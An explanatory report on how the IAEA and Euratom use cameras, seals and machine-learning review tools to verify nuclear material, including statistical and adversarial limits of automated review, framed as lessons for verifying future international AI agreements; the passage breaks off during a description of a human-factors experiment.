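# Automated surveillance review in IAEA safeguards and what it suggests for verifying AI agreements

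## What does the IAEA have to verify, and with how many people?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an autonomous organization within the United Nations system, based in Vienna. Its two jobs since 1957 have been to promote the civilian use of nuclear technology and to check that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons programs. The measures it uses for these checks are called safeguards. Inspectors carry out some of them in person, while others depend on cameras, seals and radiation sensors that stay in a plant after the inspectors leave. Since the late 1990s, a growing share of this equipment has sent its data directly to IAEA offices, and the agency has recently begun to use machine learning to review the camera images. Few other international bodies have automated part of their verification work for so long.

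### What a state promises

Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. The state first reports all the material it has, and inspectors verify that report. After that, the state keeps records, reports changes and lets inspectors in to compare the paperwork with the material.

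The agency is therefore checking records that others keep, and the quality of those records varies. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), some states had still not set up the national accounting system that their agreements require. Some national authorities lacked legal powers or resources, or were not independent of the operators they were supposed to oversee. The agency spent extra money and effort working around these gaps.

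Not every state has accepted such wide coverage. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have agreements that apply only to specified facilities and items. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer a list of facilities, and the agency picks from it; in 2023 it applied safeguards at ten of them. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. The original 1974 version suspended even the initial report and the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states that still rely on that version.

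The purpose of a comprehensive safeguards agreement is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Both "significant" and "timely" are defined numerically. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

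The time the IAEA allows for detecting a diversion depends on how much work a state would have to do to turn the material into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is one month. For 8 kg of plutonium in spent reactor fuel, it is three months, because the fuel assemblies are intensely radioactive and the state would have to separate the plutonium chemically. For natural uranium, it is one year, because the uranium would first have to be enriched or irradiated in a reactor. These goals drive how often the agency inspects. If a pond holds spent fuel, the agency needs some assurance several times a year that the fuel is still there, even if nothing has happened since the last check.

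### Accounting, seals and cameras

The core of the system is material accounting, which is bookkeeping backed by physical checks. For each accounting area in a plant, the books give an expected closing stock:

expected closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

The operator then takes a physical inventory, which inspectors verify by counting items, measuring radiation or taking samples for a laboratory. The expected stock minus the stock found is the "material unaccounted for". In a store of intact fuel assemblies this should be zero, since an assembly is either present or missing. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases it is almost never zero, because every measurement carries some error. Suppose such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures the total to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the theft of one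 significant quantity could go unnoticed. The agency statistically evaluates the material balance at every such plant that holds or processes more than one significant quantity. But better statistics cannot remove the measurement error, so the agency also needs measures other than accounting.

Seals provide some of that help and also save labor. After inspectors measure a container's contents, they can seal it and skip the measurement next time if the seal is intact. The metal seal in use since the 1960s is about the size of a coin. A wire runs around the object and ends inside a cap with unique markings on its inner surface. The *Safeguards* issue of the IAEA Bulletin (2022) describes how the inspector checks the wire, cuts it and takes the whole seal back to Vienna for examination. A newer design lets the inspector compare photographs on the spot. With either kind, nobody can open the container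 and hide the fact, though the seal doesn't physically keep anyone out.

An operator cannot work in a sealed room, though, so the agency uses cameras in places such as the hall above a spent fuel pond, where staff routinely move fuel. The cameras record images between inspections. In what the agency calls surveillance review, someone later examines the images for events that matter to safeguards and compares them with what the operator declared. If the images show a transport cask over the pond in a week for which the operator reported no shipment, inspectors will want an explanation.

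Seals, cameras and sensors together maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered the material since the agency last verified it. As long as the record has no gaps, the agency can rely on its earlier measurements instead of repeating them. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, the agency may have to verify the material again, which is very hard in some stores, such as those with heavy casks welded shut.

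### Material that nobody declared

All of this concerns material the agency knows about. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had undeclared nuclear activities, although both had signed comprehensive agreements. The agency already had the authority to ask whether a declaration was complete, but it had few means of finding out.

The remedy was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997. A state that adopts it reports on more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mining, research and certain imports and exports. It also grants inspectors complementary access to places beyond the usual inspection points. They can enter within 24 hours, sometimes with only two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an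 Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

Each year the IAEA issues a safeguards conclusion, its formal finding about a state's nuclear material and activities. If the state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the agency can check whether all its information about the state is consistent, including the state's own reports, inspection results, satellite images, trade data and other open sources. If it finds no sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants, or undeclared material or activities, it draws the broader conclusion that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use.

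Reaching the broader conclusion takes time. In 2024 the IAEA drew it for 75 states, most recently Morocco. For 61 others with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, its conclusion covered only declared material, because its evaluation was still under way. Of the 190 states under safeguards, it drew no conclusion for the 15 with the 1974 small quantities protocol.

A state that receives the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, a set of measures that relies less on inspections. A bomb program needs both diverted material and somewhere to process it, so if the agency is fairly confident that no secret plant exists, it can check the declared ones less often. Seventy states were under integrated safeguards for all or part of 2023. Moving to integrated safeguards saved many inspection days, so any estimate of what automation has saved has to separate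 the two effects.

### The work and the people

In a video shown at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, the IAEA gave its figures for the previous year: nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images (Xinhua, 2026, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*).

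In 2022, the IAEA Bulletin reported that only about 275 of the roughly 870 staff in the Department of Safeguards were regularly deployed inspectors. A later IAEA brochure, which refers to 190 states under safeguards, gives the number as "over 275". The German news site heise online puts it at 350 in the title of *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, but the agency's own count is safer to use. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which only eleven people completed in the year to June 2025.

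Divided among 275 inspectors, the agency's 2023 totals come to about five sites and 860 significant quantities each. Inspectors averaged a little over 50 days each in the field that year, but they spent less time than that inside facilities because the agency's count of field days includes travel and rest. A stricter unit is the person-day of inspection, which is one inspector with access to a facility on one day, for up to eight hours. It excludes all work at headquarters.

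Inspectors spend much of a person-day on things other than verification. In the IAEA Bulletin's account of a typical visit, two to ten inspectors may drive for hours to reach the site, then need about half an hour to clear security. They meet the operator and go through the accounting records. In the afternoon they put on protective clothing and work for four to six hours, carrying up to 15 kg of equipment. They may check cameras and seals, take dust samples, or stand on a bridge over a spent fuel pond while one of them identifies assemblies through a viewing device and another compares them with the list. In the evening they meet the operator again and divide up the report. Automating one of these tasks shortens the visit, but it saves the journey only if it makes the whole visit unnecessary.

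The IAEA's workload has changed relative to its resources. The table compares figures from the agency's one-page summary for 2023 with 2018 figures from an agency brochure hosted by the American Nuclear Society.

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 212,814 | 235,939 |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 | 1,367 |
| Field verifications | 3,011 | 3,136 |
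| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 165 |
| Regular safeguards budget (million euros) | 138.6 | 162 |
| Staff | 918 (with contractors) | 848 |

The amount of material grew by 11 percent in five years, while field days rose by only 5 percent. Material had already grown by 24 percent between 2010 and 2018. By 2025 the number of field verifications had fallen back below 3,000, while purchases of satellite images had risen by more than half since 2023. The number of cameras fell between 2018 and 2023, so what the agency does with the data is a better measure of its automation than how many devices it has.

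The budget's 17 percent increase was slightly less than the rise in euro-area consumer prices over the same years, so in real terms the agency had no more to spend on each kilogram of nuclear material than before, and probably less. In 1985 the Geneva Group, made up of the largest contributors to the United Nations, called for zero real growth, meaning that the agency's budget should rise only with inflation. Governments have since made exceptions, for instance after the Chernobyl accident, but have largely kept to this limit. Bargaining among member states helps keep it in place, because by custom money for safeguards has to stay in balance with money for technical cooperation, which many developing countries care about more. Voluntary contributions, which add to the regular budget, paid for about 28 million euros of safeguards spending in 2023.

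The IAEA has little control over its workload because it has a legal duty to apply safeguards wherever an agreement is in force. New plants add work at once, and retired plants remain under safeguards until the agency has confirmed their decommissioning. Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department of Safeguards, said of the 2024 results that "our workload will only keep growing". Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the agency, writes in the article *Viewpoint* that, in his view, the department's finances are under more strain than ever.

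The IAEA has more material to verify and no prospect of many more inspectors, so it has checked less, chosen its checks better, and used equipment and software for part of the job. Integrated safeguards cut routine visits in countries that had earned some trust. A recent overhaul of how the agency plans its work in each state had to fit within existing resources, and in almost every state it left the expected number of field activities unchanged or lower. The IAEA named advanced technology and better randomization of inspections as the key to making this work. It also uses remote data transmission, which relieves inspectors of collecting data on site, and software that helps them review the data.

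However, equipment is expensive to buy and replace. In June 2025 the department's asset register listed about 55,600 items, which had cost more than 259 million euros, well over a year's regular budget. The department expects that from the late 2020s, replacing them will require more money than it has received for that purpose in the past. Someone must also review the images from every camera, so an agency that cuts travel can end up with more work at headquarters.

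A future AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits or sets conditions on the development or use of AI, would need some body to check that its parties comply. Like the IAEA, that body would probably have to monitor a fast-growing industry with a limited staff, because governments would be reluctant to pay for a large inspectorate. It might turn to machines to make up for the shortage of inspectors, as the IAEA has been trying to do for decades. Which parts of the IAEA's work did machines take over, which parts still needed a person, and how much of that would apply to an AI agreement?

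## How is surveillance footage reviewed, and what has machine learning changed?

IAEA inspectors told researchers that their most time-consuming surveillance reviews were of spent fuel transfers from a reactor's pond to dry storage. The agency later built its first machine-learning tools for reviewing this footage.

### From the pond to the silo

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, take fresh fuel several times a day while they run. The spent fuel cools in a pond for around five years. The operator then loads it into a shielded cask, lifts the cask out and dries it. The cask is driven to a storage site, normally within a few kilometres, and the fuel is put into a silo. The IAEA wants to be sure that all the fuel that leaves the pond reaches the silo.

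According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, the agency puts cameras in storage areas, in and near ponds, and at every point material can pass through. The cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than film and are easier to process. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. It can be long in a store where removing anything requires setting up a crane first, but it has to be shorter in an enrichment plant.

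Even so, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 4,300 in a month, and one that takes a picture every second produces about 2.6 million. A single cask transfer can last one to two weeks, according to inspectors cited in *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018). If four cameras cover the route and each takes a picture every minute, a two-week transfer produces about 80,000 images.

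An inspector reviews the images at the plant during an inspection or, if the site has a data link, at an IAEA office. The review software first checks that the record is complete. A black image may mean that the lights went out or that someone covered the lens, and a missing image is a gap in continuity of knowledge. The software then marks the images in which something changed. The inspector looks through these, follows the cask from one camera's view into the next, and notes when it entered and left the pond hall and when it arrived at the silo.

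The images cannot show what is inside the cask, so radiation detectors on the cask and at the silo record whether fuel is present. The inspector compares their readings with the images, which should show a cause for any change in the radiation level.

Finally, the inspector compares the number and dates of the cask movements with the operator's declaration and asks the operator about any mismatch. The inspector's report then becomes part of the evidence for the safeguards conclusion.

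### Why motion detection saved so little time

Until recently the only automated help in all this was motion detection, also called scene-change detection. In its simplest form the software compares each picture with the one before it and adds up the differences:

change score = sum over all pixels of | brightness now − brightness before |

If the score exceeds a threshold, the software flags the picture. The inspector can limit the scoring to one part of the view, such as a doorway or the surface of the pond.

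Flagging pixel changes works well in a locked store where nothing should move. During a cask transfer, however, a pond hall is full of people, cranes and containers, all of which change pixels, and the calculation can't tell a cask from a cleaner's trolley. Minutes may pass between pictures, so it also flags anything people have moved, switched on or left behind in the meantime. A higher threshold would remove many of these false alarms, but it could also miss a cask at the far end of the hall, which covers only a small part of the picture. Missing a cask is much worse than spending a minute checking a false alarm, so it makes sense to set a low threshold and accept a long list of flags.

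*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors at some facilities needed several working days to review one month of footage. Several compounding factors made cask transfers slow to review. Inspectors look closely because the material matters a great deal, and they have to track one object through several camera views, which is difficult even when the object stands still. They are also often under pressure to finish. Cui and colleagues add that the work was prone to error, as one would expect when most pictures show nothing of interest. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2020), a report on a meeting of agency staff and outside experts, describes the footage as largely static and the events that matter as infrequent, and warns that the agency's new cameras might increase the workload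 by producing more and better images.

Some of the improvement since then has nothing to do with machine learning. For more than two decades, inspectors had used a program called the General Advanced Review Software. In *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) present its replacement, which plays images from several cameras side by side and in sync, so inspectors can follow a cask from one view to the next. It also detects motion better, lets inspectors save a half-finished review, and produces a fuller report. A cross-section of IAEA inspectors tried it, and based on their feedback, the developers expected it to cut review time significantly. Part of the speedup the agency reports may therefore come from better review software.

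### Training software to recognize a cask

An object detector flags pictures that contain a cask, whether or not anything has moved. To build one, people draw boxes around the casks in a large set of pictures, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network (a program with many adjustable numerical weights) until its boxes match the drawn ones. Older detectors proposed thousands of regions in each picture and then classified them one at a time. Cui and colleagues wanted a model fast enough to run on an inspector's laptop inside a plant, so they chose YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which computes the position and type of every object in a single pass.

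Getting the images was harder than choosing the model. Training a detector from scratch normally takes thousands or tens of thousands of labeled images. Safeguards images are confidential, plant operators worry about trade secrets, and in 2020 there was still no standard agreement under which states let the IAEA use footage to develop algorithms. The researchers got around part of the problem with transfer learning, starting with a network that others had already trained on everyday objects such as dogs, cars and plates. Its early layers detect edges and simple shapes, which are much the same in a pond hall as in a street. The new training could therefore concentrate on the later layers, which distinguish kinds of objects, and a few hundred images can be enough for that.

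Cui and colleagues, at the US national laboratories Brookhaven and Sandia, used no images from real plants. At Sandia, staff used cranes to move white drums, which stood in for spent fuel casks, into and out of a concrete pit 7.6 metres deep. At Brookhaven, cameras filmed a building where workers repackage radioactive waste. The team labeled about 650 images, and the detector achieved a mean average precision of about 80 percent on the waste-packaging scenes.

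The 2021 proof of concept used real footage. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, from the IAEA and the same two laboratories, collected 2,384 images of spent fuel casks from 23 cameras in five nuclear facilities and labeled them by hand. They trained a version of the model, YOLOv3, on roughly 1,900 of the images and tested it on 475 others. The model reached a mean average precision of 92.9 percent. Models trained on fewer images did almost as well, which helps because the IAEA has trouble getting labeled images.

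It would be easy to read the 92.9 percent as the share of casks that the detector found, but it means something else. The measure combines two quantities:

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false alarms)

recall = correct detections / (correct detections + missed objects)

The detector attaches a confidence score to every box it draws, and the user sets a cutoff below which boxes are ignored. A higher cutoff gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a test with 100 casks.

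| Cutoff | Casks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 1 | 99% | 70% |
| Medium | 90 | 6 | 94% | 90% |
| Loose | 98 | 40 | 71% | 98% |

Plotting precision against recall for every possible cutoff gives a curve. The area under it is the average precision for one type of object, and the mean over all types is the mean average precision. A perfect detector would score 100 percent. The measure is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff. But an inspector can't use it to predict how many casks the software will miss in daily use, since that depends on the cutoff the agency picks.

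A box normally counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew, and Cui and colleagues found that their score depended closely on how precisely people had drawn the boxes. Some of the missing 7 percent may therefore be casks that the detector found but boxed imprecisely. However, the 475 test images were drawn at random from the same collection as the training images. The detector had probably been trained on most of the 23 camera views, so the test shows little about how it would perform in a sixth facility.

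The score also measures how well the software does on single pictures, while inspectors care about events. A cask that spends two days in a pond hall appears in hundreds of pictures, so the software can miss it in many of them and still flag the move. But it may miss the cask in many pictures in a row, for instance when a parked crane blocks the view all afternoon.

Reviewers need to know when a cask enters or leaves the pool, not just that one is standing in the hall. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, therefore trained another kind of network, which processes a sequence of images in order, and had some initial success in detecting these movements. An inspector who started one of these models from within the review program might wait a long time for it to finish, so the researchers proposed running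 the models on images as they arrived at headquarters. The results would then be ready before anyone opened the review.

By 2024 the agency had built such a system. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained only to detect the movement of casks from the ponds of CANDU plants to dry storage. Cameras send their images to the agency, and dedicated servers run the networks on them automatically. The results appear as flags beside the relevant images in the Next Generation Surveillance Review software. The software can also create a report template that lists the detected activities from a predefined set. The inspector opens the flagged images, decides what happened and completes the report. In the agency's tests, the networks found relevant activity far more accurately than motion detection did.

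The prefilled report changes the inspector's task from searching the footage to checking a draft. This is faster and probably less tiring, but an inspector confirming a list of six cask movements is less likely to notice a seventh that isn't on it.

### One small model for each camera

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has the same problem as the IAEA. Its inspectors check nuclear material throughout the European Union and review surveillance footage in Luxembourg. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has developed a tool for them using a different approach.

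Its researchers first looked for ways to train detectors with very few real pictures. Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022), in *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, combined existing models with computer-generated images and a small number of real ones, with encouraging laboratory results. But plants differ so much that each type of facility would need its own labelled training data. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, point out that an inspectorate cannot hire an outside firm to do the labelling because the images are too sensitive. At the IAEA's 2020 workshop, Peter Klimek of the Medical University of Vienna said that on a medical project with similar methods, his team had spent over 90 percent of its time preparing data.

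*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Next Generation Model Trainer, a tool that lets inspectors do the labeling and is designed to need as little of it as possible. The tool trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest in that camera's view, such as a single doorway. The paper also reports the results of a validation campaign at the inspectorates.

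Each model has two parts. A large vision model, which others have already trained on general images, turns each picture of the doorway into a long list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar numbers. A small classifier then labels each list relevant or irrelevant. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Only this small classifier has to be trained on pictures from the plant, so training is quick and needs few examples.

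Two techniques reduce the labeling further. In active learning, the software selects the pictures whose labels would improve the classifier most, typically those it classifies with the least confidence, and the inspector labels them. In label propagation, the software copies a label from one picture to others that closely resemble it, so one click can label many pictures. The inspector labels a few pictures, the classifier trains again, and the process repeats until the results are good enough. This is close to an idea from the IAEA's 2020 workshop, a tool that would let inspectors label pictures during a review.

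A model this narrow has an easier task than a general cask detector because the camera is fixed, the walls and machinery behind the doorway stay the same, and the model doesn't have to work anywhere else. But an inspectorate with several hundred cameras might need a thousand or more models, and it has to test each one before relying on it. If the operator moves a camera or rebuilds part of the hall, the model may need retraining. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes quick initial training on limited data, followed by a lengthy period of testing and validation with the inspectors. Part of the labor therefore moves from reviewing footage to preparing models. That should be worthwhile for a camera that will watch the same doorway for ten years, but it may not be for one that covers a three-month campaign.

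The same publication reports that, over six months, the tool reduced the number of events an inspector had to examine from 700 to 11, a cut of 98 percent. The figure comes from Euratom's reviews, not the IAEA's, and the tool's developer published it.

The cut from 700 events to 11 is a favorable case, since the Joint Research Centre writes that the tool "can" achieve it. The possible reduction depends on the location as well as the software. If 200 of the 700 events had been real cask movements, no tool could have shortened the list to 11 without missing most of them. The largest reductions will come where motion detection performs worst, in areas with a lot of ordinary traffic and few movements of nuclear material.

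Cutting events by 98 percent also saves less than 98 percent of the working time, because an inspector can dismiss a picture of a man with a ladder in seconds but needs much longer to follow a real cask movement and compare it with the declaration. Suppose each of the 689 irrelevant events takes 20 seconds and each of the 11 others takes 15 minutes. Removing the irrelevant events would then shorten the review from about six and a half hours to two and three quarters, a saving of less than 60 percent. The saving would be larger if dismissals took longer. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still catches everything that matters, but 11 events are too few to show how often it would miss one.

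The IAEA also plans to build the trainer into its own review software, where it will work alongside the agency's object detection. Six IAEA staff helped write the 2026 paper. The two tools complement each other fairly well, because a general cask detector can serve a whole family of similar plants, such as Canada's CANDU reactors, while small models suit the many places where no two cameras have a comparable view.

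### Events that nobody has labeled

All of these tools detect what people have trained them to detect. A state that wanted to divert spent fuel might avoid moving it in a familiar cask through a monitored doorway. If it used a container of an unusual shape, a cask detector might miss it, whereas crude motion detection would have flagged the change. Replacing motion detection with object detection gives inspectors a shorter list of events to review but makes them more likely to miss something unexpected. This risk is limited because moving spent fuel requires heavy shielding and a crane, which are hard to keep out of the picture.

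In *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity*, Smith, Hannasch and colleagues (2021) tried to detect unusual activity without specifying it beforehand, because nobody can list every possible anomaly and inspectors have a "low tolerance for false negatives", meaning missed events. They trained a network on footage of normal operations to predict the next picture in a sequence. When something unusual happens, the prediction is wrong, and the size of the error serves as an alarm. A graph of the error over time shows where in the footage to look, and a map of the differences shows which part of the picture caused it. The footage doesn't need to be labelled, but someone has to choose training footage that shows only normal operations.

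The test at Sandia used a container about five feet tall. The network learned from sequences in which the container left a drying area, so sequences in which it came back along the same path counted as atypical. The differences stood out clearly in the results. But the trial covered only seven movements, some of them used in training, and a container traveling in the wrong direction is a much simpler anomaly than a diversion by someone who knows where the cameras are. In a working plant, unusual things also happen every week for innocent reasons such as repairs, visitors or a new forklift, so a detector of unusual events could easily bring back the long lists of false alarms that the other tools were meant to remove.

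Another approach lets inspectors search the images in words. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, uses multimodal models, which have learned from both pictures and text. Such a model converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture of a yellow drum and the words "yellow drum" have similar embeddings. An inspector can then search a month of footage by typing a description, and the software ranks the images by how close their embeddings are to the description's, without anyone having to train a drum detector first.

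This would help most when an inspector already has a question. If a radiation sensor recorded an unexplained peak one night, a text search could quickly find every picture from that night showing a container or an open hatch. The laboratory tried its toolkit during a training exercise, using images that resembled safeguards footage. The computers ran the object detection overnight, and participants saw the results on the last day. They liked the text prompts, which is encouraging but doesn't show how accurate the searches were. General models have learned mostly from everyday pictures, so a search for "forklift" will probably work better than a search for a particular type of transfer cask. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues name the lack of pretrained models for safeguards objects as one of the main difficulties in their field.

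### How widely inspectors use it

By mid-2025, about seven years after the experiments with white drums, the IAEA had authorized deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA says inspectors now spend substantially less time on these reviews, but it has not quantified the saving. Euratom's inspectors are introducing the Joint Research Centre's tool at installations across the European Union.

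Seven is a small share of the 165 facilities from which the agency was receiving data remotely in 2023. In the year to June 2025, the agency authorized a different program for more than 20 additional facilities. It developed that program with the European Commission to help inspectors review and analyze data from installed equipment. Deep learning has spread more slowly, mostly for reasons raised at the 2020 workshop: the data is confidential, labels are scarce, and inspectors need time to trust the software. The outside experts at that workshop advised the agency to start with one small, well-understood problem, and it did so with CANDU casks.

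If each of the seven Canadian facilities used to need three days of review for every month of footage, the total was roughly 250 working days a year, or slightly more than one full-time inspector's work. Eliminating all of that work would be a modest saving for a department of more than 800 people, though a welcome one among 275 inspectors. Days saved at headquarters also do not appear in the count of person-days of inspection.

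Some of the time saved will go into reviewing more images. The IAEA and Canada are working on a plan to rely more on installed equipment at CANDU reactors and their dry stores. By mid-2025 the agency had finished installing cameras at one site and was still discussing equipment and funding for others. Faster review makes it practical to install cameras whose footage nobody would otherwise have had time to review. The agency may end up with better coverage but about as much review work as before.

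In both the IAEA's system and Euratom's, the software selects images, but an inspector still decides what they show, compares them with the declaration and takes up any discrepancy with the operator. If the inspector doubts the software's flags, they will look through the rest of the footage anyway, and the software will save very little time. Participants in the 2020 workshop expected trust in the algorithms to take time to build, however well the algorithms performed.

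## How reliable must automated review be before inspectors can skip footage?

Missing an event is far worse than raising a false alarm, which takes an inspector a minute or so to check. When surveillance software misses an event, nothing draws anyone's attention to it, so the agency goes on believing that its continuity of knowledge is intact and relying on an old measurement that may no longer describe what is in the store.

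If automated review misses the removal of spent fuel, later measurements will not reveal it for much of the world's stock. ESARDA (2021), the European association for safeguards research, points out that much of all nuclear material is now in shielded pipework or in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for stocktaking. The IAEA used to aim for a numerical probability of detecting a diversion, but it can calculate one only where it regularly measures stocks and flows. For fuel in closed casks, it depends mainly on cameras and seals.

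The difference in cost leads to a simple rule for setting the software's cutoff. It should flag a picture if

chance that the event is real × cost of missing it > chance that it is not real × cost of a false alarm

If missing an event is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag anything with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, by IAEA safeguards official Sokolov (2021), likewise lists a "need to penalize false-negatives" in surveillance. The rule has a limit because a reviewer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms will not look carefully at the next one, so each extra alarm makes the others less useful.

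An inspector who looks only at flagged pictures instead of all the footage cannot catch what the software misses, however skilled or suspicious they are. Inspectors have accepted some of this risk for decades, since motion detection also picks out pictures for them. But it is fairly easy to predict what motion detection will miss, such as a small change at the far end of a hall. A neural network's misses are harder to predict, so the agency has to test for them.

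### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose the software misses a share *m* of real events. If the events are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* events in a test is (1 − *m*)^*n*. A high miss rate makes a perfect score unlikely, so a perfect score is evidence against a high miss rate. The usual convention is to rule out any miss rate that would have produced a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *m*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives the 95 percent upper bound:

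highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Real events in the test, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The Joint Research Centre writes that the output of its tool, which cut 700 events to 11, "must be totally reliable". No finite test can show that. Even if all 11 events were real and the tool missed none, its true miss rate could be as high as 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent would take 299 real events with no misses, or 473 with one miss. A site that produces 11 real events every six months would need almost 14 years to reach 299.

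Pooling events from many cameras is quicker, but Casado-Coscolla and colleagues train a separate model for each camera and area of interest, so a good average over hundreds of models can hide a few bad ones.

Testing the software also requires knowing which events really happened. In routine work, the operator's declaration provides most of this information. If the operator declares six cask movements and the software finds five, the inspector goes back to the footage and looks for the sixth. Every declared movement therefore tests the software with little extra work, and missing one does little harm because the mismatch reveals the error. If the software misses an undeclared movement, there is no such mismatch. Unless a radiation detector or a seal reveals the movement, inspectors will learn of it only if the software flags it, and tests on declared movements include no events of this kind.

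The formula also assumes that the events are independent and representative of those the software will later review. Independence is doubtful even if the plant's operator is honest. Ten transfers in one campaign, with the same cask under the same lamps, are closer to one test repeated ten times than to ten separate tests, so the true bound is weaker than the one in the table.

### A state that chooses how to cheat

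The bigger problem is that randomly chosen test events may not represent the conditions a state would create to hide a removal. Imagine software that misses 0.1 percent of events in normal conditions and 30 percent when scaffolding blocks part of the view. If scaffolding is up for 1 percent of events, the overall miss rate is about 0.4 percent, and the software would catch every event in a random test of 299 about three times in ten. A state that wanted to remove fuel would put up scaffolding first, so the software would miss the removal 30 percent of the time, or close to 100 percent if the state found a container that the software never recognizes.

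The state has ways of finding such weaknesses. Its plant staff work in front of the cameras every day, and they control the lighting, the cranes and the choice of containers. They also hear the inspectors' questions, so if they carry out an odd but innocent movement and nobody asks about it, they learn something about what the review overlooks.

A diversion could take several trips, but a state that has found a container and a route that escape the software will use them again, and the software will probably miss every trip for the same reason. With a miss rate of 24 percent, the chance of missing three trips would be only 1.4 percent if the misses were independent.

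In *Resilient Machine Learning*, a survey of the nuclear industry, Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2024) argue that developers need to test both the model and its data against deliberate attack. The data matter here because the training images come from the plants under surveillance. According to Shoman (2024), in *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*, Sandia has given the IAEA an anomaly detector that learns only from normal behavior. An operator who often moved strange containers during the training period could teach the detector that strange containers are normal. Even without deceit, algorithms still have trouble telling a one-off oddity from a lasting change in how a site works, as Saimir Baci of the company Ivadolabs told the IAEA's 2020 workshop.

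Real diversions would make the best test material, but almost no recordings of them exist. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describe the same shortage for satellite images in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, because there are few historical examples and a state could take many different routes. Developers therefore test on the images they have. Thomas and colleagues' score of 92.9 percent came from 475 test pictures of spent fuel casks, the objects the network had learned to find.

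The closest substitute is staged cheating, in which a cooperative state could let a team try to move dummy containers past the cameras by any means the team chose. The experts at the 2020 workshop proposed field trials in supportive states, but to collect training data. Staged attempts would expose weaknesses that routine footage never reveals. They would not yield a trustworthy miss rate, because a state might cheat in a way the team had not thought of.

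Human reviewers, like neural networks, can be misled by taking past experience as a guide to the future. Before the discovery of Iraq's program in the early 1990s, there had never been a major intentional violation of safeguards, and Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* lists complacency and confirmation bias among the reasons the agency did not look harder. Inspectors' judgment was only part of the problem, because they were not allowed to use media reports at the time.

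### What people do with a machine's suggestions

If software might miss something, an obvious safeguard is to have a person check its work. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories measured how well people do this in five online experiments and analyzed the answers of 1,435 people (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*). Each participant looked at 120 cloudy gray images and decided whether each one contained a perfect T. Every image had ten letter-like shapes. In 60 percent of the images, one shape was a T, and all the other shapes were L-like with an off-center crossbar.

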